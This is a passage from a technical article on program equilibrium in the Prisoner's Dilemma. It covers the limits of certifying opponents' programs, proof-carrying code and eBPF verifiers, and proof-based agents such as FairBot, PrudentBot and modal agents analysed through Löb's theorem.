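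One experiment covered all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every program that ever performed the forbidden operation did so by its sixth step, so an eight-step test made no mistakes. Methods that gave a verdict only on conclusive evidence certified 98.2% of the programs for this rule. For the confidentiality rule, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose correct label Pérez-Acle could establish.

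The larger experiment used the 2.2 million random programs mentioned earlier, with 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24. About 1.6% of them performed the forbidden operation, and longer programs tended to do so later. For each test, the table shows the highest share of violators it missed at any program length.

| Steps in the test | Violators missed |
|---|---|
| 8 | up to 30.2% |
| 16 | up to 2.9% |
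| 32 | up to 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in total |
| 128 or more | none |

At every length, at least half of the violators had performed the operation by step 6, and the slowest of all did so at step 123. The counts exclude programs whose correct label Pérez-Acle could not establish, so a few very slow violators may be missing.

No fixed number of steps is enough for all programs, because a program can count down from any number before it acts. Pérez-Acle also tested the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It passed every test of up to a million steps. A similar program that searched for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

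A more serious limitation for program games is that these programs do not read an opponent, which a conditional cooperator must do before it moves. If CliqueBot's text has 1,000 characters and it compares one character per step, a 128-step test ends long before CliqueBot cooperates. A program that runs its opponent takes even longer because it must wait for the opponent's move before making its own.

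Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) prove, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, that a fast algorithm decides halting for almost all Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. The share of *n*-state machines it decides approaches 100% as *n* grows. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls this kind of problem *almost decidable*.

The algorithm runs the machine for *n* steps and gives an answer if the machine halts or moves off the left end of the tape before it repeats a state. A large random machine enters a new state at nearly every early step, and each new state is equally likely to send it left or right. Its position therefore changes like a random walk, which eventually moves off the left end of such a tape with probability 1. Almost all random machines do this early, so the algorithm succeeds on them.

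If a crash counts as defection, almost every random machine is a defector, and a certifier that certifies nothing is right about almost all of them, so accuracy on random programs is a poor measure of usefulness. The result depends on the type of machine. The proof fails for machines whose tape has no ends, and Hamkins and Miasnikov leave that case open. Across all these machine types, they can show only that about 13.5% of machines are easy to judge, because those machines have no instruction that leads to halting. They add that if texts with syntax errors counted as C++ programs, almost every C++ program would be trivial.

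### Certifying enough programs

Designers choose their programs, so a certifier has to recognise the programs they are likely to choose. Let *P* be the set of programs that have the property, and let *O* be the programs in *P* that the certifier must certify. It must not certify any program outside *P*. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 states that a certifier that always answers can meet these requirements exactly when some decidable set lies between *O* and *P*, and a certifier that may run forever can meet them exactly when some semi-decidable set does.

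The proof is that the programs a certifier certifies form a set of the required kind, and any procedure that recognises such a set can serve as a certifier. If *O* is all of *P*, then *A* must equal *P*, and the theorem becomes an older result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider.

In a program game, *P* is the set of programs that cooperate with *p*, and *O* contains those that *p*'s designer wants *p* to cooperate with. Cooperation can be sustained in equilibrium even if *O* contains only *p* itself, in which case *p* only has to compare the other program's text with its own. If *p* is to cooperate with strangers, *O* also has to include programs that they wrote independently, and the hard part is describing those programs.

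Making *O* smaller does not always help. Suppose the certifier only has to certify cooperators whose text begins with the comment "friend", and may leave infinitely many others uncertified. Anyone can add this comment to a program without changing its moves, so a sound certifier that always answered and certified every labelled cooperator could be used to decide whether any program cooperates. Pérez-Acle proves a general version of this, with labels that mark each case as mandatory or optional.

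The task becomes possible when a certifier can tell from a program's form how to judge it. Pérez-Acle's example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. In a program game, a certifier could recognise loop-free programs by their text, run them on *p*'s text and certify those that output C. This works for infinitely many programs. In Tennenholtz's loop-free language, however, a program can only check whether the opponent's text matches its own. If it cooperates with one program whose text differs from its own, it cooperates with all of them, including DefectBot, so it cannot protect itself.

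In a program game, opponents read *p*, which contains the certifier, so changing the certifier can change which programs cooperate with *p*. For example, if a designer adds a second approved text to CliqueBot, the result is no longer a copy of CliqueBot, so every ordinary CliqueBot defects against it.

Simple rules may also certify a smaller share of programs as the programs grow. Pérez-Acle classified all machines with three, four or five states in a model where exact answers are possible. The simplest sound rule certifies a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. This rule certified 71.9% of the compliant machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

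A certifier that must never make a mistake cannot certify more programs by tossing coins. If it has any chance of certifying a program, some finite sequence of tosses leads it to do so, and a deterministic procedure can find it by trying every finite sequence.

### Proofs supplied by the other designer

A certifier has much less work if a program's author supplies the proof. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed this in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* for programs that run inside the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and each program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.

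*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the process. The recipient's software derives a logical formula from the program. If the formula can be proved, the program is safe. The program's author proves the formula and attaches the proof. The recipient derives the formula again, checks the proof, and can then run the program repeatedly without further checks. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the proof still shows that the program is safe.

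Checking a given proof is decidable, since the proof is finite and the checker only has to confirm that every step follows the rules. Finding a proof may be much harder, and if a safe program has no proof, an unlimited search for one never ends. Attached proofs therefore do not make a certifier complete, and Proposition 3.10 still applies. They help by leaving the search to the program's author, who may already know why the program is safe.

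The Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, rejects any program that it cannot prove safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *n* bytes. The second starts where the first ends and has at most 800 − *n* bytes, so the program never writes past the end. However, the verifier tracks the second record's starting point and length separately. Each can be as large as 800, so it calculates that the record might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. A 33-step proof, which takes up 852 bytes, shows that the second record always fits. Research systems that accept such proofs can admit thousands of safe programs that the kernel had rejected.

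This makes soundness depend on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker of one of these systems. For some steps, the checker accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. They showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel. In a program game, a forged proof would let a defector collect 3 and leave its opponent with 0. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs and that its running time grows at most linearly with input size. A player would need a time guarantee too, because an opponent could attach a proof that takes extremely long to check.

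Proof-carrying code fits a program game only partly, because designers submit their programs without knowing the opponent's and so cannot attach a proof about that particular match. They can attach a proof that covers all matches, such as a proof that their program always halts. A program *p* could check the opponent's proof, run the opponent on *p*'s text and cooperate if the output is C. It would then certify every program that cooperates with *p* and carries a valid proof of halting, whatever its style or language.

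But *p* cannot carry such a proof itself. If it did, then when *p* played against a copy of itself, it would accept the proof and run the copy, which would accept the proof and run another copy, and so on forever. The proof that *p* halts would then be false, which is impossible in a sound proof system. For the same reason, two different programs that both use this method defect against each other. If each accepted the other's proof, each would run the other without end. FairBot avoids this because it searches for a proof about the opponent's move instead of running the opponent.

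### Why designers would write recognisable programs

Suppose *p* has a sound certifier, cooperates with the opponents it certifies, and defects against all others. A certified opponent cooperates with *p*, so both designers get 2. The designer of an uncertified opponent gets at most 1. *As long as p certifies at least one program, the best replies to p are exactly the programs that it certifies.* A designer who knows the certifier and expects to meet *p* therefore has no reason to submit a cooperator that the certifier misses.

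Critch and colleagues make a similar argument about FairBot(*k*), the FairBot with a limit on proof length. They say it rewards "legible cooperation", meaning cooperation that is easy to verify, but not tangled "spaghetti code". It also cooperates with programs that themselves reward legible cooperation. They leave open the question of under what conditions a population containing such programs would evolve until every program rewards legible cooperation.

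Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments using replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these dynamics can favour cooperative programs, and cooperation increased when programs received more information about each other. The experiments varied how much programs could learn about their opponents, not how clearly designers write.

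Programmers who write for the Linux kernel adapt to its verifier. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to safe eBPF programs because the verifier rejected them. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that was too complex for the verifier. In one project, the developers needed seven programs for a task that should have taken two. Other developers rewrote their source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow. Necula expected authors to adapt in a similar way, by adding checks that make a program's safety easier to prove.

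A verifier that accepts only programs it recognises can reject a program after a small change that makes no difference to its behaviour. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reports that the error message gives the place where verification stopped, although the problem arose earlier, so developers have to work out for themselves what the verifier needed. The 72 changes come from people who found a solution, so they do not show how many gave up. Kernel developers can also try again after a rejection, whereas a designer in a program game submits once.

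### When the opponent's certifier is unknown

The incentive to be recognisable is weaker for a designer who does not know which certifier the opponent will use. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to submit any of 1,000 versions of CliqueBot that differ only in their comments. A program can be an exact copy of only one version, so a designer who copies one earns 2 if the guess is right and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.001. DefectBot earns 1, so the gain from being recognisable is only 0.001.

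The problem disappears if some program satisfies every certifier it is likely to face. Different versions of the Linux kernel have different bugs in their verifiers. Jia and colleagues describe how developers of the networking project Cilium rewrote a correct program so that every version would accept it. The developers could do this because they knew the versions and some programs were acceptable to all of them.

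A common standard would make such overlap more likely. Necula notes that widespread use of proof-carrying code would require all recipients to adopt the same logic. Critch and colleagues see a trade-off in program games between letting designers write different programs and verifying those programs quickly. But two designers who can agree on a standard could also agree to submit the same program text, as CliqueBot requires, so a standard is more useful than CliqueBot only if it leaves them free to write different programs.

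Some certifiers work together without any agreement on text. Oesterheld studied four programs that their authors had designed to cooperate more robustly than CliqueBot. One is FairBot, and the other three work as follows:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.
- PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and also that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a chosen probability *θ*.
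- The *ε*-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability *ε* and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the move.

Any two of the four designs cooperate and form an equilibrium if *θ* is at most 1 − *ε*. A designer who submits one of them therefore does not need to know which of the four the opponent chose. CliqueBot does not reach mutual cooperation with any of them. The result covers only these four designs, and Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length.

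The condition on *θ* can prevent cooperation even when both designers are well-meaning. Suppose PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability 0.95, and the other program cooperates at random with probability 0.1. That program defects against DefectBot only 90% of the time, so PrudentBot defects. The other program then cooperates one time in ten and otherwise copies the defection. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot's designer gets 1.2 on average and the other designer gets 0.9. Each would have got 2 if PrudentBot's threshold had been 0.9.

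## Searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. Because the proof is about the opponent's behaviour, FairBot can cooperate with programs its designer has never seen.

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot using proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA). PA is about whole numbers, but one can encode a program's text and the steps of its run as numbers, so PA can express claims such as "*X* cooperates with FairBot". One can encode proofs the same way, so PA can also express claims about what PA proves. For any claim *φ*, let □*φ* be the claim "PA proves *φ*". FairBot cooperates with *X* exactly when □(*X* cooperates with FairBot) is true.

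If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable. FairBot cooperates with *X* only if PA proves that *X* cooperates with FairBot, and everything a sound system proves is true.

A FairBot can lose if it uses an unsound system, meaning one that proves some falsehoods. Suppose we add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves a contradiction. The new system is unsound, though it is consistent by a theorem of Gödel's. Let the opponent be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates once it finds one. It never finds one, so it never cooperates. But the new system proves that the opponent cooperates, so a FairBot using that system cooperates and gets 0.

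### Two FairBots in a circle

Each of two FairBots cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit this description. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* explains why one might expect defection. Each program needs a proof of the other's cooperation before it cooperates, and neither has an instruction to take a "leap of faith", so neither seems able to go first.

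A FairBot goes through all possible proofs instead of running its opponent or waiting for it. The list of proofs is the same whatever the opponent does. The two programs cooperate if that list contains a proof that they do.

Vladimir Slepnev first showed that it does in the blog post *AI cooperation in practice*, which was online by August 2010. The post begins with a puzzle about a single program that checks all proofs up to some enormous size. The program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. Slepnev argued that it returns 1. The second puzzle has two programs, each of which returns 1 if it finds a proof that both return the same value. Both return 1, even if they use different proof systems and different size limits.

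Slepnev had studied the subject for only four days and offered the answers as tentative, but readers then checked the proofs. According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, the condition in the second puzzle is equivalent to FairBot's.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: *if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ*. The arrow means "implies".

Although whatever PA proves is true, PA doesn't prove □*φ* → *φ* for every claim *φ*. For example, let *φ* be a contradiction, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA doesn't prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

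The proof of Löb's theorem uses a claim that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma, the arithmetic counterpart of Kleene's recursion theorem, gives a claim *ψ* that PA proves equivalent to □*ψ* → *φ*. So *ψ* amounts to "if PA proves this claim, then *φ*". Now suppose that PA proves □*φ* → *φ*.

1. If PA proves *ψ*, then PA also proves □*ψ*, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. Together, *ψ* and □*ψ* imply *φ*, so PA proves *φ* as well. This whole argument can take place inside PA, so PA proves □*ψ* → □*φ*.
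2. Combining this with □*φ* → *φ*, PA proves □*ψ* → *φ*.
3. That claim is equivalent to *ψ*, so PA proves *ψ*.
4. Since PA proves *ψ*, it also proves □*ψ*.
5. From steps 2 and 4, PA proves *φ*.

Suppose FairBot plays against a copy of itself, and let *φ* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves □*φ* → *φ*, because FairBot is defined to cooperate if there is a proof of *φ* in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *φ*, so the two copies cooperate. The same reasoning doesn't work for DefectBot, since no proof would make it cooperate.

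Whether the programs cooperate or defect depends on which action a proof triggers. If a program defects exactly when there is a proof that its opponent defects against it, then by the same argument, PA proves that two copies of the program defect. Duclaux and colleagues confirm this result for CupodBot, a version with a limit on proof length.

### Two differently written FairBots

Two identical programs make the same move anyway, so the case of two different texts is more informative. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two such programs. Let *A* be the claim that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and let *B* be the claim that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. Barasz and colleagues show that PA proves each of these lines:

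1. □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other cooperates with it.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). This combines the two implications in line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

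Both programs therefore cooperate. Since both are also unexploitable, they form a program equilibrium.

Only line 1 depends on the programs, and it requires just that they act on a proof. Their designers can therefore use different programming languages or different ways of encoding programs as numbers. Two CliqueBots that differed in these ways would defect against each other.

The FairBots can use different proof systems, as long as PA can show that both systems prove everything PA proves. Both programs then accept a proof in PA, and the five lines still hold. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two systems may contradict each other. One could add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other the axiom that PA is inconsistent. FairBots using these systems would still cooperate with each other, although other opponents could exploit the FairBot that uses the second system.

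FairBot therefore meets the stronger standard of usefulness, because it recognises cooperative programs that other people wrote independently. But it can't achieve mutual cooperation with every program designed to cooperate. CliqueBot still defects against it, and FairBot defects in return.

### A formula rather than a program

FairBot, as defined here, has no limit on the length of its proofs, so Barasz and colleagues treat it as a formula of arithmetic with one variable, which stands for the opponent. FairBot cooperates with the opponents for which the formula is true and defects against the rest. It therefore has a definite move against every opponent, but no program can compute that move in every case. For example, FairBot cooperates with the program "run *M*, then cooperate" exactly when *M* halts.

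A program that tried to implement the formula would check all proofs one after another. Against another FairBot, it would eventually find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it would then cooperate too. No such proof exists for DefectBot, so the search would run forever and the program would never reach the instruction to defect.

If running forever counts as defection, this program earns the same payoffs as the formula. The convention doesn't help an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects, because when no such proof exists, the agent would have to finish an endless search before it could cooperate.

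*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes such agents as consulting an oracle that determines whether a claim is provable. The paper treats the unlimited computing power as a simplification, since versions of Löb's theorem also exist for proofs of limited length. FairBot(*k*) is a version of FairBot that a real computer can run.

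### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. In its original version, PrudentBot cooperates with *X* if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that *X* cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that *X* defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, and the second makes it defect against opponents that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, 1 against DefectBot, and 2 against both FairBot and a copy of itself.

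The second condition needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a PA proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. To prove that FairBot defects, one must prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every claim, so proving that PA does not prove some claim would also prove that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it can never prove that a search through all of its proofs fails.

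PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. DefectBot's text shows that it defects, so PA proves that it does. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent, which the axiom added in PA+1 rules out. PA therefore has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects.

The same difficulty came up in the comments on Slepnev's post. Against an opponent that always returns 0, the program in the second puzzle must also return 0, because it could return 1 only after proving a falsehood. A reader asked why the program could not find this argument itself, which would give it a proof that both programs return 0 and so make it return 1. Slepnev replied that the argument assumes the program's proof system is correct, which the program cannot prove.

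If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and a copy of itself. Using a system stronger than PA+1 for the second condition lets it cooperate with more opponents. For example, suppose an agent cooperates only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, can prove that this agent defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 cannot. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 would cooperate with this agent and would still be unexploitable, because its first condition is the same.

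Barasz and colleagues use an example to argue that cooperating with CooperateBot isn't necessarily a virtue. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to spread it in return. The example supports defection against things whose welfare doesn't matter to the player. If the player cared about the opponent, the payoffs would change and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

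### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, like TrollBot and WaitFairBot. To define the class exactly, let *X*(*Z*) be the claim that *X* cooperates with *Z*. Then *X* is a modal agent if there are simpler modal agents *Y*₁, …, *Yₙ* and a formula *φ* such that, for every opponent *Z*, PA proves

*X*(*Z*) ↔ *φ*(*Z*(*X*), *Z*(*Y*₁), …, *Z*(*Yₙ*)).

The double arrow means "if and only if". The formula can use □ and the ordinary logical connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not" (¬), but every claim about *Z* must be inside a □. An agent of rank 0 refers to no simpler agents, and every other agent refers only to agents of lower rank, which prevents circular definitions.

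| Agent | Cooperates with *Z* if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 0 |
| DefectBot | never | 0 |
| FairBot | □*Z*(FairBot) | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □*Z*(PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬*Z*(DefectBot)) | 1 |

In PrudentBot's formula, ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves a claim exactly when PA proves that the claim follows from PA's consistency, so the formula can express the second condition without a separate symbol for PA+1.

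PrudentBot's formula has to refer to a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that a rank-0 agent *X* cooperates with FairBot, then *X* also cooperates with CooperateBot. Under that condition, PA also proves that both FairBot and CooperateBot cooperate with *X*. A rank-0 agent's formula contains no other information about its opponent, so *X* must treat the two the same way.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to other games. An agent with more than two possible moves needs several formulas to specify its choice.

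### Why every match has exactly one result

Modal agents use the language of Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), which adds the symbol □ to ordinary propositional logic. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every claim that results from replacing the formula's variables with claims of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved the harder half, that GL proves the formula whenever PA proves all of those claims. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of Solovay's theorem.

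When two modal agents meet, each one's move depends on what is provable about the other's. Substituting one formula into the other expresses a move in terms of itself. For two FairBots, the result is *p* ↔ □□*p*, where *p* is the claim that the first one cooperates. Such an equation always has a solution, by the fixed-point theorem. *If p occurs in φ(p) only inside □, then there is a formula ψ without p such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent.* *A primer on provability logic* notes that a program can compute *ψ* from *φ*, and that PA proves any arithmetic claim that solves the equation equivalent to *ψ*.

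The requirement that *p* be inside □ is essential:

| Equation | Solutions |
|---|---|
| *p* ↔ *p* | every claim |
| *p* ↔ ¬*p* | none |
| *p* ↔ □*p* | only claims that PA proves |
| *p* ↔ ¬□*p* | only claims that PA proves equivalent to its own consistency |

Some matches between the decision trees of van der Hoek and colleagues had several coherent outcomes, and others had none. Modal agents condition on proofs of moves rather than on the moves themselves, so their matches always have exactly one result.

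### Working out matches stage by stage

The numbered stages used earlier for WaitFairBot make that result easy to find. As before, □*φ* is true at a stage if *φ* held at all earlier stages, and an agent's actual move is the one it settles on. Logicians call the stages worlds. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains the general method, in which a relation specifies which worlds are visible from each one. Here, the worlds visible from each stage are all the earlier stages.

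No stage comes before stage 0, so every claim that begins with □ is true there, even □⊥. The early stages correspond to situations in which PA, or PA with some added consistency axioms, is inconsistent. PA proves any result that holds at every stage, and PA+*n* proves any result that holds from stage *n* onwards.

When FairBot plays FairBot, both agents cooperate at stage 0 because both formulas begin with □. At stage 1, each has cooperated at every earlier stage, so both cooperate again, and the same is true at every later stage. The two agents therefore cooperate, and PA proves it.

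For PrudentBot against CooperateBot, the first condition always holds because CooperateBot cooperates at every stage. The second condition takes longer to fail:

| Stage | PA is consistent (¬□⊥) | If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | PA proves the claim in the previous column | PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true | C |
| 1 | true | false | true | C |
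| 2 | true | false | false | D |
| 3 and later | true | false | false | D |

At stage 0, the claim in the third column is true only because its "if" part is false. The claim is false at stage 1, so it no longer counts as provable from stage 2 onwards. PrudentBot settles on defection and gets 3. PA+2 proves this result, but PA+1 does not.

The method also works for a contrarian agent that cooperates if and only if PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Arbital's *Modal combat* uses this agent's match against FairBot as an example.

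| Stage | FairBot's move | Contrarian agent's move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 and later | D | C |

FairBot gets 3 and the contrarian agent gets 0, as in the earlier match against a program with a sound certifier that always answers. The contrarian agent cooperates, and PA+2 proves this, but PA does not. It cooperates only because no proof exists, so unlike an ordinary program that cooperates, it leaves no finite record that could serve as a proof.

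### Why these matches are decidable

Every match between modal agents settles after a limited number of stages. Every claim beginning with □ in the match, including those in the agents' matches with simpler agents, is true at stage 0, and once it becomes false, it stays false. Together, these claims determine every move at a given stage, and therefore which of them remain true at the next. If none changes from one stage to the next, none will ever change again. So if there are *m* of these claims, nothing changes after stage *m*.

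An algorithm can therefore find the result by working through stages 0 to *m*. Barasz and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that computes results using GL, and used it to check their theorems. Critch and colleagues note that it is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of agents. The *Primer* states that deciding arbitrary GL formulas is PSPACE-complete, so it may take extremely long. But the formulas for a match have no variables left to assign, so working through the stages is enough.

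This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the language of modal agents is not universal. Its formulas can combine a fixed number of claims about provability, but they cannot run an arbitrary program *M* or quantify over all opponents. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the program "run *M*, then cooperate", which cannot be written in this language for arbitrary *M*.

The algorithm also has to start from the agents' formulas, because no procedure can decide, for every program text, whether some modal formula describes it. For any program *M*, consider a program that runs *M* for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters. It defects if *M* has not halted by then, and otherwise cooperates exactly when the opponent's text has an even number of characters. If *M* never halts, this program always defects, so DefectBot's formula describes it. If *M* halts, adding one character to a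 comment in a sufficiently long DefectBot changes the program's move. A modal agent's move can't depend on such a comment, because its formula refers only to its opponent's moves. A procedure that recognised modal agents from their text would therefore solve the halting problem.

An outside observer can predict every match between modal agents, but the agents cannot always do so. An agent's formula can refer to what PA proves about its opponent, and PA may not prove what the opponent will do, as the contrarian match shows.

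The restriction to modal agents also excludes CliqueBot. Modal agents make the same move against any two opponents that PA proves behave identically, but CliqueBot treats a rewritten version of itself differently from an exact copy. The restriction also rules out randomising agents. It rules out an agent that cooperates only with opponents it can prove unexploitable, because unexploitability is a claim about every opponent. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a tractable theory could include agents that make such general claims.

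Leaving out programs that compare texts can make an agent seem safer than it is. An agent called JustBot cooperates with *X* if and only if PA proves that *X* cooperates with FairBot. JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot, so no modal agent can tell the two apart, and none can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares texts can cooperate only with FairBot. JustBot cooperates with this program, which defects against JustBot, so JustBot's designer gets 0.

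According to Duclaux and colleagues, Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks proofs by computer. Like the original theory, it places no limit on the length of proofs.

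## Limits on time and proof length

The undecidability results assume that programs can use unlimited time and memory, but real computers are finite. A machine with a fixed memory has only finitely many states, so any program on it either stops or returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself forever. Anyone who watches long enough will see which, so the halting problem is decidable for that machine, as is every question about how its programs behave.

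The objection is correct, but "long enough" can be very long. A machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ states, and going through them all at a billion steps per second would take 40 trillion years. Reading a program's text might give the answer much sooner than running it, but Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct method can do this for every program.

Limiting the length of programs raises a similar problem. For every number *k*, only finitely many programs have at most *k* characters, so there is a finite table of correct verdicts on them. But if these programs have unlimited time and memory, no algorithm can produce the table for every *k*. If one could, we could judge any program by producing the table for its length and looking up the verdict.

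### What an exact verdict costs

A certifier that receives a program's text and a number *T* can decide whether the program cooperates within *T* steps by running it for *T* steps. By the budget theorem, any certifier that is always right about the first *T* steps must itself take about *T* steps on some program. Pérez-Acle states the theorem for the rule against performing a forbidden operation, but the proof also works with cooperation in place of that operation.

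The proof uses a contrarian with a deadline. For each *T*, let *d* be the program that works as follows:

1. Run *K* on the text of *d* and the number *T*.
2. If the verdict is that *d* cooperates within *T* steps, output D.
3. If the verdict is that it does not, output C.

Suppose *K* finishes early enough for *d* to move by step *T*. Then *d* defects if *K* predicts cooperation, and cooperates by step *T* if *K* predicts no cooperation. *K* is wrong either way, so a certifier that is always right cannot finish that early. A slower certifier avoids the contradiction because *d* has not moved by step *T*, so the correct verdict is that *d* does not cooperate within *T* steps, whatever it does later.

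The exact bound accounts for the extra time needed to run one program inside another. Let *t* be the number of steps that *K* takes on *d*. If running *K* as a subroutine multiplies its running time by at most a constant, then for large enough *T*, *t* is at least *T*/*c*, where the constant *c* depends on *K* but not on *T*.

The program *d* is short because it contains *T* only as a written number. Multiplying *T* by a thousand adds three digits to the text of *d* but makes *K*'s minimum running time about a thousand times longer. An always-right certifier therefore cannot run in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in *T*.

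Pérez-Acle tested eight certifiers against contrarians written for them, with *T* ranging from 8 to 1,024. The certifier that ran the program for all *T* steps was right every time, and the other seven were always wrong. One of the seven ran the program for *T*/2 steps and gave its verdict at step *T*/2 + 1, so the contrarian had time to do the opposite at step *T*/2 + 3.

Under the theorem, a check that is always right and gives a verdict on every program can be at most a constant factor faster, in the worst case, than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. The theorem doesn't limit average speed, and it allows fast certifiers that don't judge every program.

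For some programs, the author can spare the checker this work by supplying a certificate, a short proof that the program cooperates within *T* steps. But if every program that cooperates in time had a certificate that was short and quick to check, even for very large *T*, then every problem solvable in exponential time would belong to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check. It is not known whether this is true.

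### A certifier needs as much memory as its opponent

On a machine with *m* bits of memory, a program that has not cooperated after 2*ᵐ* steps has repeated an earlier state, so it will loop forever without cooperating. The budget theorem with *T* = 2*ᵐ* then implies that a certifier that is always right takes on the order of 2*ᵐ* steps on some program whose length is only proportional to *m*.

The certifier also needs about *m* bits of memory. A contrarian that runs the certifier on its own text and does the opposite of the verdict needs the certifier's memory plus a fixed amount. If that total were *m* bits or less, the contrarian would be one of the programs the certifier has to judge, and the verdict would be wrong.

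If two players have equally large machines, and we ignore the fixed amount, neither has room for a certifier that is right about every program the other could run. Just as exact prediction required a richer language than the opponent's in the earlier result about languages in which every program halts, here it requires a larger machine and much more time. A player without that advantage needs a certifier that leaves some programs uncertified.

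### A FairBot that always moves

FairBot(*k*) is such a player. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and write it as a short Python program. The program checks, in alphabetical order, whether each text of at most *k* characters is a valid proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects if it finds none.

FairBot(*k*) always halts, because it checks a finite list of proofs and never runs its opponent. It is also unexploitable for every *k* if its proof system is sound.

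The limit affects which programs FairBot(*k*) can prove will cooperate. FairBot(10) defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about CooperateBot's move fits into ten characters. Critch and colleagues make the same point with CupodBot(*k*), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent defects against it. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, but CupodBot(10⁹) defects, because a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove that DefectBot defects.

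Two copies of FairBot(*k*) cooperate if *k* is large enough. Löb's theorem explains why two FairBots without a limit cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee a proof short enough for FairBot(*k*) to find. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two copies of FairBot(*k*) would do, around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

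### Löb's theorem for short proofs

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let □*ₙφ* mean that *φ* has a proof of at most *n* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a claim about the number *k*. The theorem says:

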